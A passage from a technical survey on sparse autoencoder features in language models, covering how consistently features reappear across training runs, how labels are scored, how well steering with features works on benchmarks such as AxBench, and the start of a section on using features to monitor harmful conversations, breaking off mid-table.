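The effect of width may be less consistent than these results suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of features that reappear in at least 95% of runs. In Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, the share fell from 56% with 16,384 features to 48% with 65,536, but in Pythia-160M at layer 4, it rose from 42% to 63%. They used the residual stream and compared only decoder directions, and either difference from the work above could explain why their results disagree with it.

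A good label is weak evidence that a feature will reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more runs had better labels on average, but many features found in only one run also had good labels. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages, so that dictionary apparently lacked the Supreme Court feature.

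### Features take longer to settle than reconstruction

A dictionary can reconstruct well long before its features stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features that match the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Model and design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
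|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Scores on the SAEBench tasks barely changed. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.007 lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and accuracy at classifying text with one feature was 0.022 higher. None of the eight average scores differed by more than 0.06, and five of the differences were small enough to be noise. Someone who judged the 5-million-token dictionary by these scores would see little wrong with it, even though 98% of its features had no strict match in the reference.

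The threshold has a large effect on these percentages. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B, the share at 50 million tokens was 73% with a threshold of 0.3, 49% with 0.5 and 18% with 0.7. But the looser matches can be meaningless. In one pair from Gemma 2 2B, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature was for medical topics and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

The study probably measures the effect of more data with the seed held fixed. In two of its three example pairs, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other), which is very unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same weights. With different seeds, the shares could be even lower. The paper also says that every budget used the same number of training steps and that training used each activation only once, which is hard to reconcile. If the smaller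 budgets meant fewer steps, some of the gap comes from less training rather than less varied data.

Liu found the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped falling by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu also warns against checking too early, because in runs that restarted features that had stopped firing, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level of ordinary training.

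Longer training does not remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. As training increased, the share of features that almost never reappear in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The number of training tokens recorded for a dictionary therefore deserves more attention than its reconstruction score. The medical dictionaries and those built from a model's own output were trained on far fewer tokens than Gemma Scope's, so their users have more reason to check that a feature reappears in another training run.

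### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Comparing two runs shows only whether a feature appears in both. To estimate the probability that a feature appears in a run, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on the same billion tokens of FineWeb in the same order. The runs differed only in their starting weights.

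They chose one dictionary as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95, counting a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ = number of other dictionaries with a match ÷ 95

The average probability was about 0.75, but few features were near the middle. About 52% were stable (probability of at least 0.95), and about 10% were unstable (at most 0.05). These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the rule ignores the encoder.

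Unstable features usually respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word or "-el" at the end. Stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. For example, one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and another on words about peace and calm. Among features whose labels scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones.

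After seeing 100 examples, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels. A user can make the same rough judgement when browsing features, though the test included only the two extremes and would have been harder with features in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter to the model by removing some of each from the reconstruction and measuring the damage. Unstable features fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the stable features still did much more harm, both to the variance explained and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. The exception is the group of highly ranked features tied to massive activations, which rarely reappear in GPT-2.

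These figures are averages over ordinary text, so they understate the value of rare features. A feature that fires only on instructions for making explosives would have almost no effect on GPT-2's average loss, but it could still be the one needed for monitoring.

### Arbitrary features or a different basis

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations and should not be treated as the list of features the model "truly" uses. Training can reach many solutions of similar quality, and the seed determines which one. On this view, an unstable feature may not correspond to anything another run would learn.

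Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation, in which the runs capture the same content and describe it with different axes. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose part of the activation space has three dimensions, and two runs learn these directions:

| | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
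| Run 2 | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

No feature in one run has a similarity above 0.67 to any feature in the other, so the runs share no features at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets cover the same three dimensions, and both reconstruct the activation (3, 3, 3) perfectly using three features, each with a value of 3. The first run can also reconstruct (3, 0, 0) with one feature, while the second would need a negative value, which SAEs don't allow. If such activations are rare in the training text, the two sets will have nearly the same training loss.

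One test of this idea used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time, but found the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

The GPT-2 dictionaries show a similar pattern. Measured by effective rank, unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features describe the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions do. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions worked about as well on another run.

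This is good evidence that the instability has some structure, but even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of any direction in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

If runs differ only in the axes they use, a monitor that combines several related features could work with any of the dictionaries, even though no single feature carries over. If the features are arbitrary, combining them may not help. The Supreme Court feature suggests that some runs find things that others miss, so each explanation is probably true of some features.

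Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that features can be consistent across training runs and that researchers should routinely measure this consistency. They score how well the features of two runs correspond, and report 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language model activations, which they attribute to suitable design choices. They also found that the score tracks how well dictionaries recover known features on artificial data, and that more consistent features have more similar labels across runs.

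An average similarity score of 0.80 is compatible with a shared fraction of 30%, because the average can combine close matches with poor ones. If half of all pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. A report of consistency should include both numbers and the matching rule.

Song and colleagues' standard would make published findings easier to trust, since readers could see whether a feature is an accident of one run. But consistent features can still be wrong. Training favours absorption, for example, so every run might produce the same faulty feature. Reappearance is evidence that a feature doesn't depend on the seed, but a user still has to check what the feature detects.

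### Training methods that improve consistency

The design of the dictionary makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
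| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU autoencoders are the most consistent but reconstruct worst. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise, which is encouraging for users of Gemma Scope 2, where McDougall and colleagues also used it. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoders with an L1-style penalty that may account for some of the consistency, whereas the Gemma suites penalise the number of active features.

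Weight regularization adds a penalty on large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried this with TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M and three seeds. By the strict rule, the share of live features that the seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. (They ignored the sign of the similarity, so two opposite directions would count as a match even though they steer in opposite ways.)

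Most of the dictionary's features died in the process, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 when 40 were active per token. The shared portion rose from 2% of 16,384 features to 35% of 1,699, which is an increase from about 330 features to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary dictionary of that size to check.

They also report that steering worked in 13.0% of attempts with the regularized dictionary, up from 6.3% with the ordinary one. These figures count only features with a valid label. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary dictionary had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularized dictionary did. If features without a valid label count as failures, the regularized dictionary's success rate drops to 72 out of 900, or 8%, and most of the improvement disappears.

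In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain each feature so that the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions is exactly 1. This leaves training fewer ways to reach the same reconstruction. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained from different seeds were more alike with this method, which also improved reconstruction and left almost no dead features. They show the gain in consistency only as a graph, so it is hard to compare with the other methods.

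A more radical approach is to remove the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues that an encoder's one-step estimate of the code is often poor, and that a dictionary trained on poor codes depends on the seed. The paper's method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem to find the best sparse code for each activation. It also discourages features that fire together from pointing in similar directions.

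Across two language models and two image models, matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and the values of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. Choi and colleagues report improvements of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% over the best design on each measure. Classification with one or five features was about as accurate as before. A practical drawback is that a monitor would have to solve the optimisation problem for every token. Choi and colleagues tested only small models.

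One of their experiments also shows that a consistency score can be misleading. Without the rule against similar directions, the score on Pythia-160M was slightly higher (0.84 instead of 0.81), but the dictionary contained 3,191 duplicate features, compared with none when the rule was used.

Pooling combines several runs of the ordinary training method. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained GPT-2 dictionaries and removed near-duplicates. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It was more accurate at classifying text with one feature (0.673 versus 0.656) and had a higher average label score (0.850 versus 0.818). It did slightly worse on SCR and TPP, the two benchmark tests that failed the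 audit described earlier.

A modest number of runs provided enough stable features to make up most of the new dictionary, but the brief training made some of them less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction, which fits their view that such features are more than noise.

### Checking a feature without training anything

Someone who has downloaded a dictionary can't apply these methods to it, but can look for the feature in other dictionaries. This takes seconds for a single feature. The user rescales all decoder directions to length 1, multiplies the feature's direction by the other dictionary's decoder matrix, and takes the feature with the highest result as the best match. Searching back from that match is a useful second check. If its nearest neighbour in the first dictionary is a different feature, the two dictionaries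 probably divide the concept differently.

The best comparison is with a second run that used the same settings and a different seed. Gemma Scope 2 lists extra seeds for one combination of width and L0, at four layers of each model. A user whose dictionary has a different width or L0 can first find the feature's counterpart in a dictionary with that combination, then look for the counterpart in the other seeds. If the first step finds no counterpart, the cause may be feature splitting rather than the seed. Paulo and Belrose have also released the dictionaries from their study.

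The original Gemma Scope is less useful for this check than its size suggests. Paulo and Belrose say Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it used the same seed for every dictionary in the suite. Two dictionaries of the same width may therefore have started from the same weights, and a feature could appear in both because of that shared start. This also weakens comparisons between dictionaries with different L0 values, such as those in the previous section.

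Another lab's dictionary for the same model and site avoids this problem. For the residual stream after layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, a user could compare Gemma Scope with the six dictionaries from the Hugging Face user seonglae, which apparently come from two seeds. A match would be strong evidence that the feature would appear in another run, because the two sets of dictionaries differ in seed, training text, width and trainer. The lack of a match would be weak evidence, because any of those differences could explain it, as could the seonglae dictionaries probably having had much less training than Gemma Scope's.

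For monitoring, the decoder match is only a first step. Choi and colleagues found that one SAE design had decoder directions almost as consistent as those of their own design, but its feature values were much less consistent. To check the values, the user can run both dictionaries on the same tokens and correlate the two features' values. If the correlation is low, a threshold chosen for one feature will not carry over to the other.

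A few extra runs leave a lot of uncertainty about any one feature. If the true reappearance probability is p, the chance of finding a match in all of n independent runs is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

With four matches in four extra runs, the bound is only about 0.47. Even if the feature were missing from half of all future runs, four matches in a row would not be very surprising.

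| Extra runs, all with a match | 95% lower bound on reappearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 28 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

If one of the four runs has no match, the bound drops to about 0.25. If none of the four has a match, the true probability could still be as high as 0.53.

The bound treats every value of p as possible and ignores what other features do. Gerasimov and colleagues' results allow a more optimistic estimate. Suppose, roughly in line with their GPT-2 dictionaries, that 52% of features reappear with a probability of 0.98, 38% with 0.6 and 10% with 0.02. After four matches in four runs, the chance that the feature belongs to the first group is

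0.52 × 0.98⁴ ÷ (0.52 × 0.98⁴ + 0.38 × 0.6⁴ + 0.10 × 0.02⁴) ≈ 0.91

This calculation assumes that the user's dictionary resembles theirs. The answer would be lower for an early layer, where GPT-2 had many more unstable features, or for a dictionary with less training.

A feature without a match may still be usable. If the runs have only chosen different axes, the user can repeat the whole analysis in each dictionary, following the same steps as for comparing widths and L0 values. A monitor for insecure code that catches about 88% of cases in every run doesn't depend on the seed, even if it uses different features each time. The user can then report that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model has an "insecure code feature". If the monitor works in one dictionary and fails in the others, it may still be useful with that dictionary, after testing on new examples,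 but the result is only weak evidence about the model.

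## Testing a feature's label and steering with it

A feature that reappears in several dictionaries can still have a wrong label, and even a correct label may not predict the effect of steering with the feature. A label also depends on its creator's choice of text to search for activating examples, checkpoint to run on that text, and language model to write the description. Neuronpedia searched the Pile for examples for Gemma Scope's base dictionaries. Anyone who uses those labels to steer an instruct model in chats relies on descriptions based on different text and a different checkpoint. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, warn that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset used to study it.

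### Scoring a label

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score a label. In each, a language model is given the label and tries to predict the feature's behaviour. In detection, described earlier, it predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. All three measure how well the label describes when the feature fires, but they don't test how changing the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

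Random comparison texts make these tests too easy, as the "don't stop" example showed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use near misses instead. Their labelling agent, DAFI, writes some prompts that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. Coverage is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and rejection is the share of the second group that doesn't. Then

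input score = 2 × coverage × rejection ÷ (coverage + rejection)

Suppose a feature is labeled "stop" but fires only on phrases like "don't stop". Most prompts about stopping won't activate it, so coverage might be 0.3. Near misses such as "pause" won't activate it either, so rejection might be 0.95. The input score is then 0.46, which shows that the label is bad.

DAFI drafted labels for 100 Gemma Scope features from Neuronpedia's examples, and these first drafts scored 82%. Up to ten rounds of revision raised the score to 91%. Revising labels this way is practical for a user who cares about only a few features.

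### Plausible labels for random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a good label shows that a model learned something. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each dictionary.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the real and random models overlapped, but they were further apart in the smallest models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

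This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which token it is reading. A feature that fires on every "Tuesday" is easy to label, and even an untrained network can have one. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features at every layer mostly fired on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

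So a high label score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Dictionaries for real models may still contain nontrivial features, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. A feature that fires on many different words with a shared meaning is more convincing than one that fires on a single word, even if the single-word feature has a better score.

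Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the real model but made parts of the dictionary random. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. On RAVEL, the fact-editing test, this kind of dictionary did as well as the ordinary one.

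These dictionaries are only partly random. A similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of each direction's squared length to be learned, and training adjusted the encoder without restriction. Label scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder controls, so a dictionary with a random encoder is a better test of labels. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The RAVEL result matters more for steering. The score was still 0.57 to 0.62 with decoder directions fixed at random values, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues use their findings to criticize how people evaluate SAEs, but don't conclude that SAEs fail. Their results are a good reason to include random directions in any steering test.

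### Why a detector may not produce its concept

Suppose a feature fires on the word "primary". By then, the model has already read the word and is predicting the next one. Strengthening the feature may therefore make "school" more likely without making "primary" any more likely.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a feature like this at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strengths it made the model repeat "school" over and over. By contrast, the tokens that most activated a feature at layer 22 had nothing to do with hair, but steering with it produced fluent text about a girl whose "hair was a mess".

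They call the first an input feature and the second an output feature. To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, after the final normalisation, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. This is called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also on the list. The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues steer strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the best-ranked token from the list:

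P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and steering moves "hair" from rank 5,000 with a probability of 0.00001 to rank 1 with a probability of 0.8. The output score is then about 0.8. If steering only raises the token's probability to 0.001, the score can't exceed 0.001, however good the label is.

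Few features had high scores on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. A user who wants to make a model mention a topic should probably start with the later layers.

A feature with a low output score may still be useful, because the score only measures the feature's effect on particular words. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, for example, changed behaviour that no short list of words would capture.

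Other studies also find that a feature's effects may not match its label. Among Gemma Scope features for which DAFI could reliably describe both the input and output sides, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on words about cats and promotes words like "cute". In the ordinary dictionaries that Jedryszek and Crook trained, the correlation between a feature's label score and its steering success was only 0.06.

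Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose decoder direction promotes a coherent group of tokens. About a quarter of Gemma Scope's features qualified. The exact share depends on cutoffs they set by hand, but the pattern across layers was stable when they changed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last.

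These features also affect the tokens they appear to promote. In 88% to 100% of pairs at each layer, setting such a feature to zero changed the score of its top token more than removing another feature of matched size did. The remaining features may do other things, such as influence which tokens the next attention module reads from. If so, a label that names a topic would poorly describe what they do.

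### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with released SAE features to other ways of controlling a model. For each of four sites, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. They tested each concept on 10 ordinary instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

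A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. An average of 0.165 could therefore mean that about 11% of replies scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
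|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, by label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, by detection | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction from labelled examples and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Difference-in-means is the method that produced the refusal directions described earlier.

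Wu and colleagues steered only instruct models. For Gemma 2 2B, they used dictionaries trained on the base model, because no instruct ones existed. For the 9B model, they apparently used Gemma Scope's instruct dictionaries. SAE features scored about equally badly in both models, so using base-model dictionaries on an instruct model is probably not the main cause of the low scores.

The last row of the table supports the distinction between detecting a concept and producing it. For that row, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly.

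The comparison also favors the supervised methods, which learned from up to 144 examples that a language model wrote to match the label. If the label was wrong, those methods could still succeed, but the SAE feature would fail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels explain part of the SAEs' poor results. The benchmark is still a fair test of choosing features by their Neuronpedia labels, because anyone who does this faces the same problem.

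### Better features and better labels

Arad and colleagues responded by filtering out features with low output scores. They used the AxBench concepts for the 9B model.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

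They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the first row. But at layer 31, their own unfiltered features scored 0.387, so about three quarters of the improvement came from something other than the filter. They suggest the cause was a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the improvement.

The filtered averages also cover fewer concepts. In a separate sample, an output-score threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The high average doesn't apply to a concept whose feature has a low output score, whereas a prompt or a difference-in-means vector is available for every concept. The filter is most useful as a quick warning before someone spends time on a feature.

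Liu and colleagues report that DAFI picks steering features on AxBench better than the output score does.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with very low output scores, and used the 50 best matches in each forum.

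With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B instruct came close to LoRA's AxBench score in several forums, though prompting still did better. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench. Selecting features without the output score made only a modest difference, so the improvement came mostly from matching features to human tags. The choice between sparse and dense dictionaries also mattered little.

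These results show that Gemma Scope contains features that steer well, but not that it has one for any given concept. The method keeps the best 50 matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features and favours popular topics with short names. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests the topics were easier.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests steering with several features. Across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Features with directions close to a linear probe's were about equally effective, which suggests adding split features to the set.

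None of these replies makes SAE steering better than a prompt on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm that a label describes a feature's effect. Individual successes, such as the two cases in *Qwen-Scope*, show that steering can work, but a user needs success rates to know how often it will.

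### Side effects

Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models follow instructions less well with every method they used. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reports similar damage to general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed steady at low strengths, began to drop at a strength of about 40, and fell sharply between 50 and 150. The pattern was roughly the same for all the methods in the study.

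The damage also depends on the concept. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty with one method lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, but steering towards compassion did little harm. The method pushes activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and for honesty, these included activations from neutral text. This method doesn't use a released SAE, but a feature-based rule with a badly placed threshold could have the same problem.

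Some studies find almost no damage from steering. *YaPO* (2026) reports MMLU scores close to the unsteered model's for every method it compared on cultural topics. But an MMLU answer is usually a single letter, so the benchmark can miss damage that builds up over a long reply.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives a reason to test longer answers too. Its method and the baseline did about equally well on MMLU when they steered only the last token of the prompt, but its method did consistently better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require worked solutions. Steering every token with the best baseline settings made the output break down completely into strings that looked like web addresses. A strength that is safe at one token can therefore be far too high for all of them.

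Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across texts and how many other features it disturbed in a later layer. Simple statistics, such as how crowded the decoder directions are around a feature, predicted both measurements better than the feature's frequency or size did.

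The useful statistics differed between models, though. On new texts, the features that Duan's method ranked as clean were more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2, more consistent in Pythia-70M, and less disruptive in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit was small. Anyone using this method would have to refit it for each dictionary.

Duan also used a steering strength of 1 everywhere. The average activation at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a length of 149, so if the decoder direction has length 1, steering adds a vector less than 1% as long as the average activation. The results may not hold at the much higher strengths that visibly change a model's text.

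### Why a strength doesn't carry over

The size of α means little without the size of the activation it changes. A more useful number is

relative strength = α × length of d_i ÷ typical length of h

Suppose a user finds that α = 60 works well with a decoder direction of length 1 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have a typical length of 149. The relative strength is 60 ÷ 149, or 0.40. The user then uses the same α at a later layer, where the typical length is 400, and in another model, where it is 15. (The 400 and 15 are invented.) The table assumes that the feature's direction is perpendicular to the original activation.

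| Site | Typical length | Relative strength at α = 60 | Share of the steered activation's squared length | α for a relative strength of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 149 | 0.40 | 14% | 60 |
| A later layer | 400 | 0.15 | 2% | 161 |
| Another model | 15 | 4.00 | 94% | 6 |

At the later layer, the user would probably see no effect and might conclude that the feature is useless. In the other model, the feature would outweigh nearly everything else in the activation, and the text would become incoherent. The feature's size relative to the rest of the activation matters because most current models normalise the activation before each attention module and MLP, which removes differences in overall length.

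Copying a multiplier from a paper can also go wrong, because papers scale features differently. Wu and colleagues multiply their steering factor by the feature's maximum value in Neuronpedia. Arad and colleagues multiply theirs by the highest value of any feature on the current prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen use no multiplier and set the feature to fixed values from 100 to 575. Even within one convention, the same factor can produce different strengths. If two features at the same site have maximum values of 30 and 200, a factor of 2 under Wu and colleagues' convention gives α values of 60 and 400, or relative strengths of 0.40 and 2.7.

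The typical length should be a median over the kinds of token the user will steer, excluding the start token, because massive activations can distort an average. The typical distance from the mean activation is also worth measuring. If the typical length at a site is 149 but the typical distance from the mean is only 50, an α of 60 looks moderate compared with the length but is larger than that distance.

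Relative strength is a good starting point for a search, but two features at the same relative strength can have very different effects, so the user has to test a range of strengths for each feature.

### A steering test

The user first runs their own text through the checkpoint they will steer. They read examples from the top, middle and bottom of the feature's activation range, because the strongest examples may all come from one narrow context. They then write new examples and see which ones activate the feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes a check with eight texts that contain the concept, eight near misses and four neutral texts. This is enough to catch a bad label, but not to measure how often the feature fires. By the formula used for reappearance in other runs, eight hits in eight texts are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.69.

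To see what the feature produces, the user can steer with it on a few neutral prompts and look at which tokens become more likely. If these tokens have little to do with the label, the user should write a second label that describes the effect of steering. No list of words captures behaviours such as refusing a request well, so it is better to check for those by reading complete replies.

The user then tries relative strengths such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, along with their negatives if they also want to remove the concept. They use half of the prompts to choose the strength and the other half to measure the result. They should add the direction to the original activation, or keep the SAE's error term when changing the code. Otherwise the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and the SAE's errors are counted as side effects of the feature. Running the procedure at a strength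 of zero would reveal this mistake, because the output should match the unsteered model's.

Four comparisons help to explain any effect:

| Comparison | If it does as well as the feature |
|---|---|
| Several random directions of the same length | The effect comes from disturbing the model, and the feature's direction has little to do with it |
| Other features' directions, at the same length | Any typical direction in this dictionary would do |
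| A difference-in-means vector from the user's own examples | The dictionary isn't needed for this task |
| A prompt that asks for the behaviour | Steering isn't needed, unless the prompt is impractical or too easy to override |

Comparing a feature with random directions is especially important when the goal of steering is to remove a behaviour. Steering strongly in almost any direction would damage the model, and a damaged model may stop refusing harmful requests because it can no longer write a coherent refusal.

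For each method and strength, the user should measure how often the concept appears, how fluent the text is, and how well the model does on unrelated tasks. A multiple-choice exam and a set of problems with written solutions would cover both kinds of damage. The sample has to be large, because with 200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and a real drop of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same questions makes smaller drops easier to detect.

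The fairest way to compare steering methods is at strengths that harm the model's other abilities equally. Suppose steering with a feature brings the concept into 70% of replies but lowers accuracy on the maths problems by 8 points, while a difference-in-means vector brings it into 60% and lowers accuracy by 2 points. The feature has the higher success rate, but if weakening it until accuracy falls by only 2 points reduces that rate to 45%, the difference-in-means vector is the better choice for this task.

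## Monitoring with a borrowed feature

A monitor has to work on text that nobody has read yet, at a threshold its user set in advance, and the behaviour it is meant to detect is usually rare. Someone who steers a model, by contrast, can read the replies and adjust the steering strength.

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. The share of flagged conversations that are harmful then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

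| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
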